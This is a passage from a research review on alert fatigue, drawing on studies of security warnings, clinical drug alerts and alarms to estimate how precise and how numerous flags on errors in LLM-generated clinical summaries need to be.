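The best evidence on habituation comes from studies of computer security warnings, such as browser messages about unsafe websites. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track brain activity as people viewed warnings repeatedly. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with later viewings. It dropped less for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time.

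Vance and colleagues extended this to five consecutive days, scanning 15 people aged 19 to 29 and tracking their eye movements. Of the 40 warnings, half always looked the same and half appeared in four versions, with a symbol, a red background, or a zooming or jiggling animation. Participants saw each warning four times a day for three seconds each time, mixed in with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe its content was. The researchers used new pictures each day to help separate habituation from tiredness.

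The average number of fixations (points where the eyes rested) fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced the count by about 0.31 for unchanging warnings and 0.20 for varied ones. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

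A day's break restored roughly half the attention lost over a day of repeated warnings. Fixations on a warning fell by about 0.76 over its four showings in a day and rose by an average of 0.37 by the next day. Varying the warning's appearance slowed the decline but did not increase the recovery. The brain scans showed recovery on days two to four but no significant recovery on day five. This could mean that breaks help less as exposure builds up, although a direct test of the scans found no such trend.

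Fewer fixations do not necessarily mean worse decisions, because people need less time to recognize something familiar. The participants' only decision was a severity rating, and they saw 160 warnings in about 15 minutes, far more than anyone sees in ordinary computer use. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that people may habituate differently when warnings are spread out.

An online experiment comes closer to testing the effect of frequency itself. According to Vance and colleagues, Bravo-Lillo and others (2014) showed people the same dialog box at one of four frequencies and then changed its text. Showing the box more often cut the share who noticed the change immediately to about a third. A physician could similarly miss a serious drug interaction if it appeared in a box that usually contained trivial ones.

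### Permission warnings on students' phones

Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment to find out whether people's decisions changed. Each weekday, students used their own Android phones to install and rank three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and students had to pass a quiz on these before starting.

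The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of 4.7 warnings each weekday, and 37 percent of the warnings contained a risky permission. At first they rejected 87 percent of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55 percent, while those whose warnings varied in appearance rejected 76 percent.

In the model, each warning a student had already seen lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7 percent when the warning design stayed the same and about 1.2 percent when it varied. Over 70 warnings, this compounds to an 85 percent fall in the odds with the unchanging design and a 57 percent fall with the varied one.

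Students were also more likely to reject a risky app after a break of a day or more, with odds about 2.2 times as high. This estimate is imprecise, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from no effect to about a fivefold increase. The result is statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test.

Learned distrust could explain part of the decline. The risky apps never did any harm, and Vance and colleagues accept that students may have stopped believing the warnings. But the apps were equally harmless for both groups, so distrust cannot easily explain the 21-point gap between them at the end. It could still account for the entire 11-point decline in the group with varied warnings. Students may also have wanted to finish the task, since rejecting an app meant choosing another and facing another warning.

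The gap does not separate habituation from habit either, because a new design might attract more attention or might interrupt an automatic click. Dropouts add some uncertainty too, because the analysis excluded the 32 of 134 students who did not continue past the first seven days.

A hospital would have trouble copying the varied design, because if pop-ups turn red at random to stay noticeable, red can no longer mark the most dangerous drug interactions.

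### Overrides as habit

In *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, Baysari, Tariq and colleagues (2016) propose that overriding clinical alerts becomes a habit, which cues in the surroundings trigger with little conscious intention. Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign that clinicians found the alerts irrelevant. This assumes that clinicians read the alerts, which Baysari and colleagues think is unlikely when there are too many.

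If they are right, we would expect physicians to override a serious new alert that looks like the old trivial ones. Two security experiments that Vance and colleagues summarize fit this prediction. In one, people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different. In the other, people in risky situations ignored a warning less often if its buttons changed position. Moving a button disrupts a practiced click, although it may also make people look more closely at the text.

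A simulation with physicians had more mixed results. In *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts*, van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues (2010) watched 18 residents (physicians in specialist training) at a Rotterdam hospital enter 36 orders for invented patients. To imitate a busy ward, the researchers paged the residents during the task and reminded them that time was short. The orders triggered 13 alerts. The correct response was to override seven of them and to change the order for the other six. One alert concerned a dose of the heart drug digoxin that was 250 milligrams instead of 250 micrograms.

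Residents handled 30 percent of the alerts incorrectly, meaning that the action, the reason for it, or both were wrong. Most of the actions were right, but the reasoning was often wrong. Some residents, for example, planned to monitor a substance unrelated to the interaction.

The researchers classed 63 percent of the errors as rule-based, meaning that the resident had applied a bad rule or misapplied a good one. Someone who overrides by habit applies no rule, so habit was probably not the main cause of errors in this test. Habits can go undetected in interviews, however, because people who act automatically generally do not know why they did so and may supply a reason afterwards, as van der Sijs notes in the thesis that includes the study.

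Several residents overrode an alert without noticing it when it was the second one on the same screen, which suggests some automatic dismissal. Only the order for the painkiller diclofenac triggered two alerts, so the one they missed was probably about the risk of bleeding. The researchers saw signs of alert fatigue in a quarter of the residents, or four or five people. All the residents had used the hospital's system for at least three months, but the simulation had no comparison group with less exposure, so it cannot show that earlier alerts caused the fatigue.

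### How far the results apply to clinicians

Bliss and colleagues tested alarms that were true at least 25 percent of the time. Many clinical alerts are true less often than that, and we cannot assume that responses keep falling in proportion to the share of true alarms. Students in a laboratory also lose very little by ignoring a true alarm, whereas physicians know that a patient could be hurt. That should make physicians more willing to tolerate false alarms, though they are also busier.

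The phone experiment also had fewer warnings per day than most clinics do. The median clinician in the New York study received about 16 reminders per working day, and many clinicians had been receiving them for years. They may therefore have gone through a decline like the students' before researchers began to observe them.

Experienced staff may also resist the cry-wolf effect. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 collision alerts from real air traffic control operations, 45 percent of which were false. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers could watch the aircraft on radar and often changed a plane's course before the alert appeared. A physician cannot watch for a drug interaction in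 this way and may learn of the danger only from the alert.

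## Tests of flags on generated clinical summaries

In laboratory experiments, people learned to ignore warnings that were usually wrong. How often a flag on a summary is wrong depends partly on how many errors the summary contains, and published estimates of the share of summaries with hallucinations range from 2 to 42 percent. When Bedi and colleagues tested their system, about a fifth to a half of its flags marked real errors. Three clinicians then reviewed summaries with such flags, but too briefly to show whether they would tire of the flags.

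### How often generated summaries are wrong

In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Asgari and colleagues reported that 1.47 percent of sentences in generated notes were hallucinated, meaning that the source did not support them. They reported an omission rate of 3.45 percent, which Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) also cite in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. Bedi and colleagues tested five collections of summaries, in which 4.4 to 8.5 percent of sentences were unsupported. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) counted summaries rather than sentences, and found hallucinations in 42 percent of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits and omissions in 47 percent.

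The rates of 1.47 and 42 percent differ less than they appear to, because the first is per sentence and the second is per summary. If every sentence had an independent 1.47 percent chance of being wrong, a 33-sentence summary, like the one from the clinic visit described earlier, would have a 39 percent chance of containing at least one error. That figure would be lower if errors cluster in a few summaries, as they may.

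The lowest rate comes from physicians who used the drafts at work. Stanford University (2026) describes a pilot at its own hospital, published in *JAMA Network Open* on May 8. For ten weeks, 11 hospital physicians received nightly drafts from MedAgentBrief, the summarizer with citations described earlier. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that, in feedback on 100 drafts, the physicians noted hallucinations in 2 percent, inaccuracies in 20 percent and omissions in 25 percent.

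Bedi and colleagues would count many of those inaccuracies as unsupported sentences, because their definition includes statements that contradict the source. Up to 22 percent of the Stanford drafts contained an error by that definition. The physicians also chose which 100 drafts to comment on. They had used 88 of these, and the other 12 came from the 165 they had not used. If they discarded the worst drafts without comment, the true rates are higher.

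Whether an error counts as a hallucination or an inaccuracy depends on the reader. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, clinicians found 11 errors in the AI-written summaries but called only one a hallucination. In that case, the summary said a clinician had increased the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's control was worsening. According to the record, the clinician had increased it because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. Another rater could reasonably have called this error an inaccuracy.

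Even when they use the same definition, clinicians disagree about which sentences are wrong. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, two clinicians checked 228 sentences from generated hospital courses. One marked 12 as unsupported and the other marked six, but they agreed on only four. GPT-5, the language model that supplied the study's reference labels, marked 14. The base rate of unsupported sentences is therefore 5.3, 2.6 or 6.1 percent, depending on which labels are used.

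Physicians who read summaries for their own use report many more omissions than hallucinations. Kahl and colleagues collected comments from ten physicians who tried a summarizer built into the record system at UC San Diego Health in 2024. Of their comments on 147 summaries, 46 mentioned missing information and five mentioned hallucinations or errors. One of the five was about a summary that called a patient's severe aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) moderate. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could process only a few notes at a time, so some omissions may not occur with current models.

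| Study | What it counted | Hallucinated or unsupported | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Bedi and colleagues | Summary sentences, five collections | 4.4–8.5% | Not comparable |
| Williams and colleagues | Summaries of emergency visits | 42% | 47% |
| Kahl and colleagues | Comments on 147 summaries | 5 | 46 |
| Stanford pilot | Summaries with physician feedback | 2%, plus inaccuracies in 20% | 25% |

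Omissions may be more common than these reports suggest, because a physician has to know the chart to notice anything missing. At Stanford, the omissions often concerned plans for stable chronic conditions or uncertainty about the diagnosis. Physicians judged that 88 percent of the unedited drafts had no potential for harm. Many of the errors a flag might catch would therefore not have hurt anyone.

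### How many flags marked real errors

Bedi and colleagues set the threshold to limit the share of summaries that contain at least one unsupported sentence without a flag. They use summaries with labeled errors to choose the lowest threshold that keeps this share within the limit, with a small correction for sample size. With 350 labeled summaries and a limit of 15 percent, at most 51 may contain an unflagged error. The limit then holds on average for new summaries of the same kind, though not for every type of patient.

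Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, wrote the summaries, and GPT-5-mini rated each sentence. At a limit of 15 percent, the system flagged 8 to 24 percent of sentences and caught 83 to 95 percent of the labeled errors. The paper doesn't report the precision of these flags, but the formula from the first section yields an estimate.

| Material summarized | Base rate | Share flagged | Recall | Flags per summary | Precision (our arithmetic) |
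|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic conversations | 4.4% | 13.7% | 87.5% | 3.7 | 28% |
| Hospital notes, for the hospital course | 6.1% | 13.5% | 85.7% | 2.3 | 39% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 6.6% | 24.4% | 82.9% | 1.2 | 22% |
| All notes from an admission, for discharge | 8.5% | 22.6% | 94.9% | 8.1 | 36% |
| Biomedical articles | 4.4% | 7.7% | 86.2% | 1.0 | 49% |

The precision figures are approximate because the base rates come from whole collections, while the other figures come from repeated test samples. They still compare well with many drug alerts. In the emergency department described earlier, only about 7 percent of alerts were appropriate.

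Even so, a physician who signs five discharge summaries a day would see about 40 flags, about 26 of them false. Those flags would be about as precise as the less reliable alarms that Bliss and colleagues tested on students, though physicians can also judge a flag by the sentence it marks.

Precision was lowest for X-ray reports partly because the system flagged more than the limit required. An unflagged error appeared in 5.7 percent of the reports, well under the permitted 15 percent. The judge's average scores came in steps of 0.1, and many sentences probably shared the same score, so even a small reduction in the threshold would have removed many flags at once.

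Catching the last few errors takes many extra flags. With an untuned threshold of 0.5, the system flagged 11.7 percent of the sentences in clinic notes, and 18.3 percent of the notes contained an unflagged error. Flagging 13.7 percent of the sentences reduced the share of notes with an unflagged error to 12.2 percent. For every 100 notes, this meant about 54 more flags and six fewer notes with an unflagged error, or about nine extra flags for each note that no longer had one.

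Precision also depends on whose labels we use. In the hospital courses that clinicians checked, the system flagged 13 of the 14 sentences that GPT-5 labeled unsupported, 10 of the first clinician's 12 and all six of the second clinician's. If it flagged 13.5 percent of these sentences, as it did in the wider test, its precision would be about 42 percent by GPT-5's labels, 32 percent by the first clinician's and 19 percent by the second's. At 19 percent, there would be about four false flags for every correct one.

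Recall was better when clinicians supplied the labels. Across three collections, the system flagged 73 of the 83 sentences they marked, or 88 percent, counting a sentence twice if both clinicians marked it. But GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini belong to the same model family and can miss the same errors. In the clinic notes, GPT-5 missed 19 sentences that clinicians considered unsupported, and GPT-5-mini gave seven of these a perfect support score. Any threshold that caught those seven would also flag every other sentence.

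Errors that both models overlook also make the limit less reliable. Bedi and colleagues simulated this by removing the labels from errors that the judge had rated as supported and resetting the threshold. In the worst case, 27 percent of discharge summaries contained an unflagged error, although the nominal limit was still 15 percent.

### Weaker detectors and different summarizers

A hospital may prefer a detector that runs on its own computers, to avoid sending patient data elsewhere. Bedi and colleagues tested several such detectors at the same 15 percent limit. One was a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Another, AlignScore, rates whether two texts agree, and a third compares numerical representations of the texts' content. They also tried Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, as the judge.

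| Detector | Clinic notes: share flagged | Clinic notes: precision | Hospital courses: share flagged | Hospital courses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.7% | 28% | 13.5% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4% | 22% | 14.5% | 37% |
| NLI model | 48.3% | 8% | 61.2% | 8% |
| AlignScore | 66.3% | 6% | 58.7% | 9% |
| Text similarity | 86.0% | 5% | 84.8% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 4% | 100% | 6% |

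We again calculated the precision figures ourselves. All six detectors roughly met the limit, but the weaker ones did so by flagging half or more of the text. Qwen3.5-4B flagged every sentence, so it missed no errors but gave the reader no help in finding them. In clinic notes, 4.4 percent of the sentences were wrong, so flags placed at random would have a precision of about 4.4 percent, and the text-similarity flags were barely more precise than that.

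GPT-5-mini may have an unfair advantage because a related model supplied the labels. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google developed separately, needed only slightly more flags, so GPT-5-mini's relation to the labeling model probably explains little of the gap between the large language models and the other detectors.

The choice of summarizer mattered nearly as much. When Bedi and colleagues replaced Llama 3.3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini and set the threshold again, the system had to flag 37 to 62 percent of summary sentences. The researchers suggest that these models write more sentences that the judge rates as only partly supported.

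The system missed 1 percent of the unsupported sentences in GPT-5's clinic notes, but 13.5 percent of the notes contained at least one that it missed. That means it missed an average of at least 0.135 unsupported sentences per note. If those were 1 percent of the total, the notes averaged at least about 13 unsupported sentences each. The same calculation gives about one per note for Llama 3.3, which agrees with its measured base rate. Many of the additional flags were therefore correct according to the labels. GPT-5 may have written longer notes, or added plausible advice that the doctor never gave.

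The calculation gives at least two unsupported sentences for each hospital course by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Stanford physicians also read hospital courses by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but noted hallucinations or inaccuracies in only about a fifth of them. Stanford's workflow checked its drafts against the notes in several steps, which may have removed errors. The physicians were probably also looking for mistakes that mattered to the patient, and would not have reported every sentence that went slightly beyond the notes. If so, a system that flagged more than a third of the sentences would seem mostly wrong to them, even if its flags matched the reference labels.

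### Flags for missing information

Marking omissions takes far more highlighting than marking unsupported sentences. Bedi and colleagues again set a limit of 15 percent, this time on the average share of important omissions that the system failed to highlight in the source. To meet this limit, the system highlighted 26 percent of the sentences in X-ray findings and 66 percent of those in the notes for discharge summaries. For discharge summaries, that was about 236 sentences per admission, so the reader would have to review most of the chart. About a fifth of those highlights repeated text that clinicians had copied from one note to another.

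In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) display only the highest-ranked candidate omissions. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict the sentences from clinical notes that physicians had included in their summaries. For a new admission, the system takes the 100 sentences most likely to belong in the summary, and a language model checks which of them the generated draft leaves out.

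Two physicians then reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 admissions without knowing which system had produced them. At least one physician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful omissions, a precision of 56 percent. When a language model judged importance instead, the average was 3.3, or 33 percent.

Requiring both physicians to agree would lower both figures. A language model also wrote a short explanation of each candidate's place in the patient's history, which may have made some candidates more persuasive. The physicians' verdicts show how good the list was, but not whether clinicians would ignore it in practice, because the physicians were judging candidates for a study. A list of ten also can't show how many other omissions the system missed.

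### Three clinicians reviewing flagged summaries

Of the researchers discussed here, only Bedi and colleagues tested how flags on clinical summaries affect the people reviewing them. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 summaries of clinic visits or hospital stays. The researchers randomly assigned each summary to appear with or without flags, which gave 37 reviews with flags and 38 without. The clinicians read the source and the summary, highlighted important source sentences missing from the summary, and edited the summary.

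| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or the system | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Unsupported sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise from 50.4 to 79.0 percent is the study's main result, but it does not measure the clinicians' attention, because an omission counted if the system highlighted it, whether or not the clinician noticed. A clinician who ignored every highlight would still have scored higher with the system than without it.

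The clinicians' own highlights are more informative. The clinicians found 60.3 percent of the omissions when they had flags and 50.4 percent when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08, one-sided test). With flags, one clinician's rate rose from 70 to 71 percent, another's from 63 to 76 percent, and the third's from 20 to 33 percent.

The flags did not clearly improve the edited summaries. When GPT-5 checked 70 of them, the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points in both groups. Clinicians with flags may have noticed more omissions but judged that some were not worth adding. No clinician graded the final summaries, so we can't tell whether those judgments were right.

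Clinicians saw an average of 25.1 omission flags per review, of which only 17.7 percent, or between four and five, matched the reference labels. But they highlighted 52.2 percent of the flagged sentences. They may have been deferring to the system, but their standard for an important omission was also broader than the labels. With or without flags, they highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15.2 percent of their highlights matched the labels. A better test of deference would compare how often clinicians highlight the same sentences with the flags shown and with them hidden.

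The flags on unsupported sentences had no clear effect. Clinicians who saw flags corrected slightly more unsupported sentences overall, but they edited 51 percent of the flagged ones and 58 percent of the unflagged ones. If the flags had prompted the corrections, we would expect the flagged sentences to have the higher rate.

The overall figure of 56 percent is also closer to the rate for unflagged sentences, which suggests that more than half of the errors had no flag. The study used an earlier version of the system, whose flags differ from those the current version would produce. The study therefore offers little guidance on how clinicians would respond to flags that catch more than 80 percent of errors.

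Edits are a poor measure of response to flags because clinicians change text for many reasons. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revising hospital courses to meet a quality standard changed an average of 31.5 percent of the generated text and 44.8 percent of the text written by other physicians. One clinician in the study by Bedi and colleagues reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would change both flagged and unflagged sentences.

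Flags did not measurably lengthen the reviews, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of a minute or more. The task may also have understated the time needed to check flags, because these clinicians had to search the source notes for omissions even when they saw no flags, and so had often read the relevant passage already. A physician who would otherwise skim and sign the summary would have to open the notes to check a flag, so each false flag would add time.

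After their sessions, the clinicians rated their trust in the flags at an average of 3.8 out of 5, based on six responses. Each clinician took part in only two sessions and saw about 12 flagged summaries, with roughly 300 omission flags in total. That is a lot for two sessions but far less exposure than months of daily use. The published results do not compare the first session with the second.

### Other experiments with highlighted text

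Outside medicine, *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that mark the facts supporting an answer. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers that language models had given to arithmetic or reading questions. Those who saw the highlights checked faster than those who saw plain text. The highlights did not mark possible errors, so the result does not show that flags would save time. Supporting highlights could also make a wrong answer look well founded.

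*HoT* cites a 2019 experiment by Ramírez and colleagues in which people sorted texts into categories. Good highlights reduced the time and effort this took, but poor ones made people less accurate. Poor highlights may draw attention away from the passages that matter. Flags on summaries could plausibly do the same if most of them are false and some errors have no flag.

Numerical confidence scores may not help readers decide which flags to check. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. Participants could not tell right answers from wrong ones when the scores were similar. Likewise, a physician who knows that one flag in three is correct still has to check the chart to find out which one.

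Showing the evidence may therefore work better than showing a score. The same paper cites experiments by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong answers. In a chart summary, the sources would be citations like those in MedAgentBrief. The participants were not reviewing patients' charts, so the experiments only suggest that citations would help there.

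None of these studies followed clinicians long enough to observe fatigue from flags, and none varied the number of flags between clinicians. The Stanford pilot lasted ten weeks, but it tested drafts with citations rather than warnings about doubtful sentences. At UCLA, physicians' responses to a depression alert took many months to decline.

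## Choosing how many statements to flag

For now, designers have to use the evidence about alerts and some arithmetic to choose how many statements to flag. By that arithmetic, the best number is lower than a designer would choose by judging each sentence on its own, because an added flag may reduce the attention readers give to the others. How much lower depends on how quickly attention falls as flags are added.

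### What carries over from alerts

Some findings about alerts should apply to flags almost unchanged. Getty and colleagues pointed out that when errors are rare, most warnings tend to be false. People learn to distrust such warnings. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* found that student pilots complied less with traffic alerts as false alarms became more common. Readers of summaries would probably treat flags the same way.

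Other findings are less certain to apply to flags, partly because a flag does not interrupt anyone. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically dismissed alerts quickly if they appeared at a bad time, such as when staff opened a chart. One had opened the chart "with a very specific goal" and did not want to deal with anything else. A flag inside a sentence should annoy readers less, but they can also skip it more easily. Flags could still cause fatigue, since the depression alert at UCLA was also non-interruptive and physicians heavily exposed to reminders still responded to it less.

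Some of the same interviewees felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they did not rely on them. A survey of fatigue from flags could therefore give reassuring results in a hospital where nobody reads the flags.

Readers also do not have to dismiss a flag. If a physician checks a flagged sentence and finds it correct, the text looks the same as if the physician had never noticed the flag. Flags therefore have no equivalent of the override rate, the most common measure of response to drug alerts, unless the designer adds one. Readers cannot develop a habit of clicking flags away, but they could still become habituated to them, because habituation requires no action.

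Checking a flag usually takes more work than judging an alert, because the reader has to look in the notes. Clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues spent about eight seconds per source sentence, including editing time. At that pace, reading a cited passage of ten sentences takes over a minute, and searching the 115 sentences of notes behind a typical hospital course takes about 15 minutes. Few physicians would search all the notes for a flag that is probably false, so a designer who cannot link sentences to their sources can usefully flag fewer statements.

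The last difference is how much people rely on the absence of a warning. A prescriber chose the drug and usually knows something about the patient, so the absence of an alert is only one reason to go ahead. Someone reading a summary may never have seen the notes and could easily assume that the software has verified every unflagged sentence. Audits of alerts offer little guidance on this reliance because they record only the alerts that fired.

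### When a single flag is worth showing

A flag is worth showing if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

error probability × chance that the reader acts × harm avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a hospital values preventing an average error at 40 minutes of a physician's time. A check takes two minutes, and readers act on half of the flags. For a sentence with a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the expected benefit is 0.20 × 0.5 × 40, or four minutes, so the flag is worth showing. For a sentence with a 5 percent chance, the benefit is one minute, which is less than the check takes. The break-even probability is 2 ÷ (0.5 × 40), or 10 percent. If readers acted on only a quarter of the flags, the break-even probability would be 20 percent.

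This version of the rule counts two minutes for every flag, even if the reader ignores it. That is reasonable if readers look up most flagged sentences but sometimes fail to find or correct the error. If readers who ignore a flag spend no time on it, the chance that a reader acts on a flag multiplies both the checking time and the benefit, so it cancels out. The break-even probability is then the checking time divided by the harm, 2 ÷ 40, or 5 percent.

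Weather forecasters know this simpler version as the cost–loss rule. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to the hillside, so a response costs $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, so responding to a real wolf prevents a loss of $600. The boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, although up to 90 percent of his warnings could be false. In the fable, however, the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms.

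### Why the threshold rises with each flag

The rule treats each flag separately, but if more flags make readers less attentive, a new flag also reduces the benefit of the flags already there.

In an example summary, the five most doubtful sentences have error probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. If readers paid the same attention to each flag regardless of the number of flags, flagging all five sentences would cover the most errors, an average of 0.77 per summary. The table instead assumes that attention to each flag falls by 30 percent with each added flag. It sets attention to a single flag at 1 and leaves out the time and effort of checking.

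| Flags | Error probability of the added sentence | Errors flagged, on average | Attention to each flag | Relative yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Two flags give the highest yield, and five give less than half the yield of one. The third flag takes attention away from two sentences that are much more likely to be wrong. The sentence it marks has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, which might make it worth checking if it were the only one flagged.

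The same calculation gives a threshold for each new flag. With n flags already in place, adding another raises the yield only if

next error probability × new attention > sum of the earlier error probabilities × attention lost

When attention falls by 30 percent, the ratio of attention lost to attention remaining is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. To be flagged, the next sentence must therefore have an error probability above 0.43 times the sum of the error probabilities of the sentences already flagged. The threshold for the second flag is 0.17, so the sentence at 0.20 qualifies. The threshold for the third is 0.26, so the sentence at 0.10 does not.

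The 30 percent figure is only an illustration. It comes from the reminders that Ancker and colleagues studied, which were separate messages in a visit rather than marks in one document, and repeated reminders may have exaggerated the decline. For these five sentences, two flags are best if attention falls by 14 to 33 percent per flag. One flag is best if it falls by more than that, three if it falls by 7 to 14 percent, and all five only if it falls by less than about 3 percent. The confidence interval for the reminders, 18 to 40 percent, extends into the range where one flag is best.

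The advantage of the second flag is also small. If the burden of a check is 5 percent of the harm it could prevent, as in the example of 2 and 40 minutes, and only readers who check bear that burden, one flag and two flags are equally good. If more of the sentences were doubtful, more flags would be justified. For example, if all five sentences had an error probability of 0.40, three flags would be best.

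Roulston and Smith reach a similar result for weather warnings. They assume that people respond less as the share of false warnings rises. In their simplest model, the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold, so a forecaster who warns at a probability of 10 percent would get a 10 percent response. If every forecast probability is equally common and the burden of responding is very small compared with the possible loss, the best threshold is about 58 percent, whereas the cost–loss rule would put it near zero. For the shepherd boy, the formula raises the threshold from 10 to about 59 percent.

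They note that the UK's Met Office used a threshold of 60 percent for its early warnings of severe weather, which would seem far too high under the ordinary rule. However, their response curve is a convenient assumption, and they say the real relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood.

Raising the threshold does not always help much. In a second model, Roulston and Smith varied how often forecasts were confident and how much people minded false alarms. When responding cost 1 percent of the possible loss, the best threshold cut the expected cost by more than half if confident forecasts were common and people were only mildly intolerant of false alarms, but by less than 5 percent if confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of them. The reduction was small in the second case because people responded only to warnings that were almost certain, which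 the forecaster could seldom give.

Generated summaries may be closer to the second case, since most of their sentences are probably correct and a detector may rarely find one that is very likely to be wrong. If so, building a detector that can identify sentences with an 80 or 90 percent chance of being wrong would help more than choosing the ideal number of flags.

### How better summaries make flags less precise

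Suppose a hospital uses a detector that flags 86 percent of wrong sentences and 8.8 percent of correct ones. These rates are close to those of the system Bedi and colleagues tested on hospital courses, in which 6.1 percent of sentences were unsupported. The hospital then buys a better summarizer, with the 1.47 percent error rate that Asgari and colleagues reported, and keeps the same detector.

| Per 1,000 sentences | Error rate of 6.1% | Error rate of 1.47% |
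|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences | 61 | 15 |
| Wrong sentences flagged | 52 | 13 |
| Correct sentences flagged | 83 | 87 |
| Precision | 39% | 13% |

Errors fall by three-quarters, but flags fall only from 135 to about 99, because most flags were already on correct sentences. The share of flags that mark a real error drops from two in five to one in eight. If readers learn to distrust the flags, they will miss more of the 13 errors that the detector still catches. To restore a precision of 39 percent without losing recall, the detector would have to flag only about 2 percent of correct sentences.

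*Why better operators receive worse warnings* shows the same effect in an experiment on controlling an industrial process. Skilled operators prevent many of the events that should trigger a warning, so a larger share of the warnings they get are false.

The example assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same, but they may change. A better summarizer might make subtler mistakes, which would lower recall, or write in a way that leads the detector to flag more correct sentences. The tests with other summarizers in the previous section also suggest that newer models don't always write fewer unsupported sentences. A hospital that changes its summarizer should therefore label a new set of summaries and set the threshold again, whether it expects the error rate to rise or fall.

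### Four policies for setting the number

A probability cut-off follows most directly from the rule. The system flags every sentence whose chance of being wrong exceeds a set value, so a clean summary may have no flags and a poor one may have ten. The cut-off also adapts to a better summarizer if the probabilities are accurate. A raw detector score is not a probability, because the chance of an error also depends on the summarizer. A flag from the detector in the last example raises the odds of an error about tenfold, to a 39 percent chance with one summarizer and 13 percent with the other.

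Default settings are no safer. Bedi and colleagues tested several detectors at the usual score threshold of 0.5. In five of seven tests, more than 15 percent of the summaries contained an unflagged error. In another, the detector kept that share to 15 percent or less by flagging 58 percent of the sentences in chest X-ray summaries.

A fixed number of flags per summary is easier to explain to clinicians and limits their work. *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends a similar approach for intensive care, in which the clinical team agrees on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its invented example, software scores 20 patients six times a day, which gives 120 chances to alert. An alert rate of 5 percent means six alerts a day, and at a precision of 20 percent about five of them need no action. If the team will accept no more than two alerts a day, at least a third of them useful,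 the alert rate must not exceed 1.7 percent and the precision must be at least 33 percent. These limits give the team specific requirements to test a detector against, which a general complaint about too many alerts does not.

A budget of two flags per discharge summary would give a physician who signs five summaries a day ten flags, compared with about 40 under the 15 percent limit described earlier. But if both flags must always be used, some will be false whenever a summary has fewer than two errors. If 1.47 percent of sentences contain an error and each hospital course has 17 sentences, there will be one error in every four summaries, on average. Even with a perfect detector, only about one in eight flags would then mark a real error.

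Setting a maximum avoids this problem. *On the alert*, the report of a European workshop on prescribing software, recommends ranking alerts so that each prescription produces at most one relevant alert. The workshop participants left the question of how best to balance sensitivity and specificity to further research.

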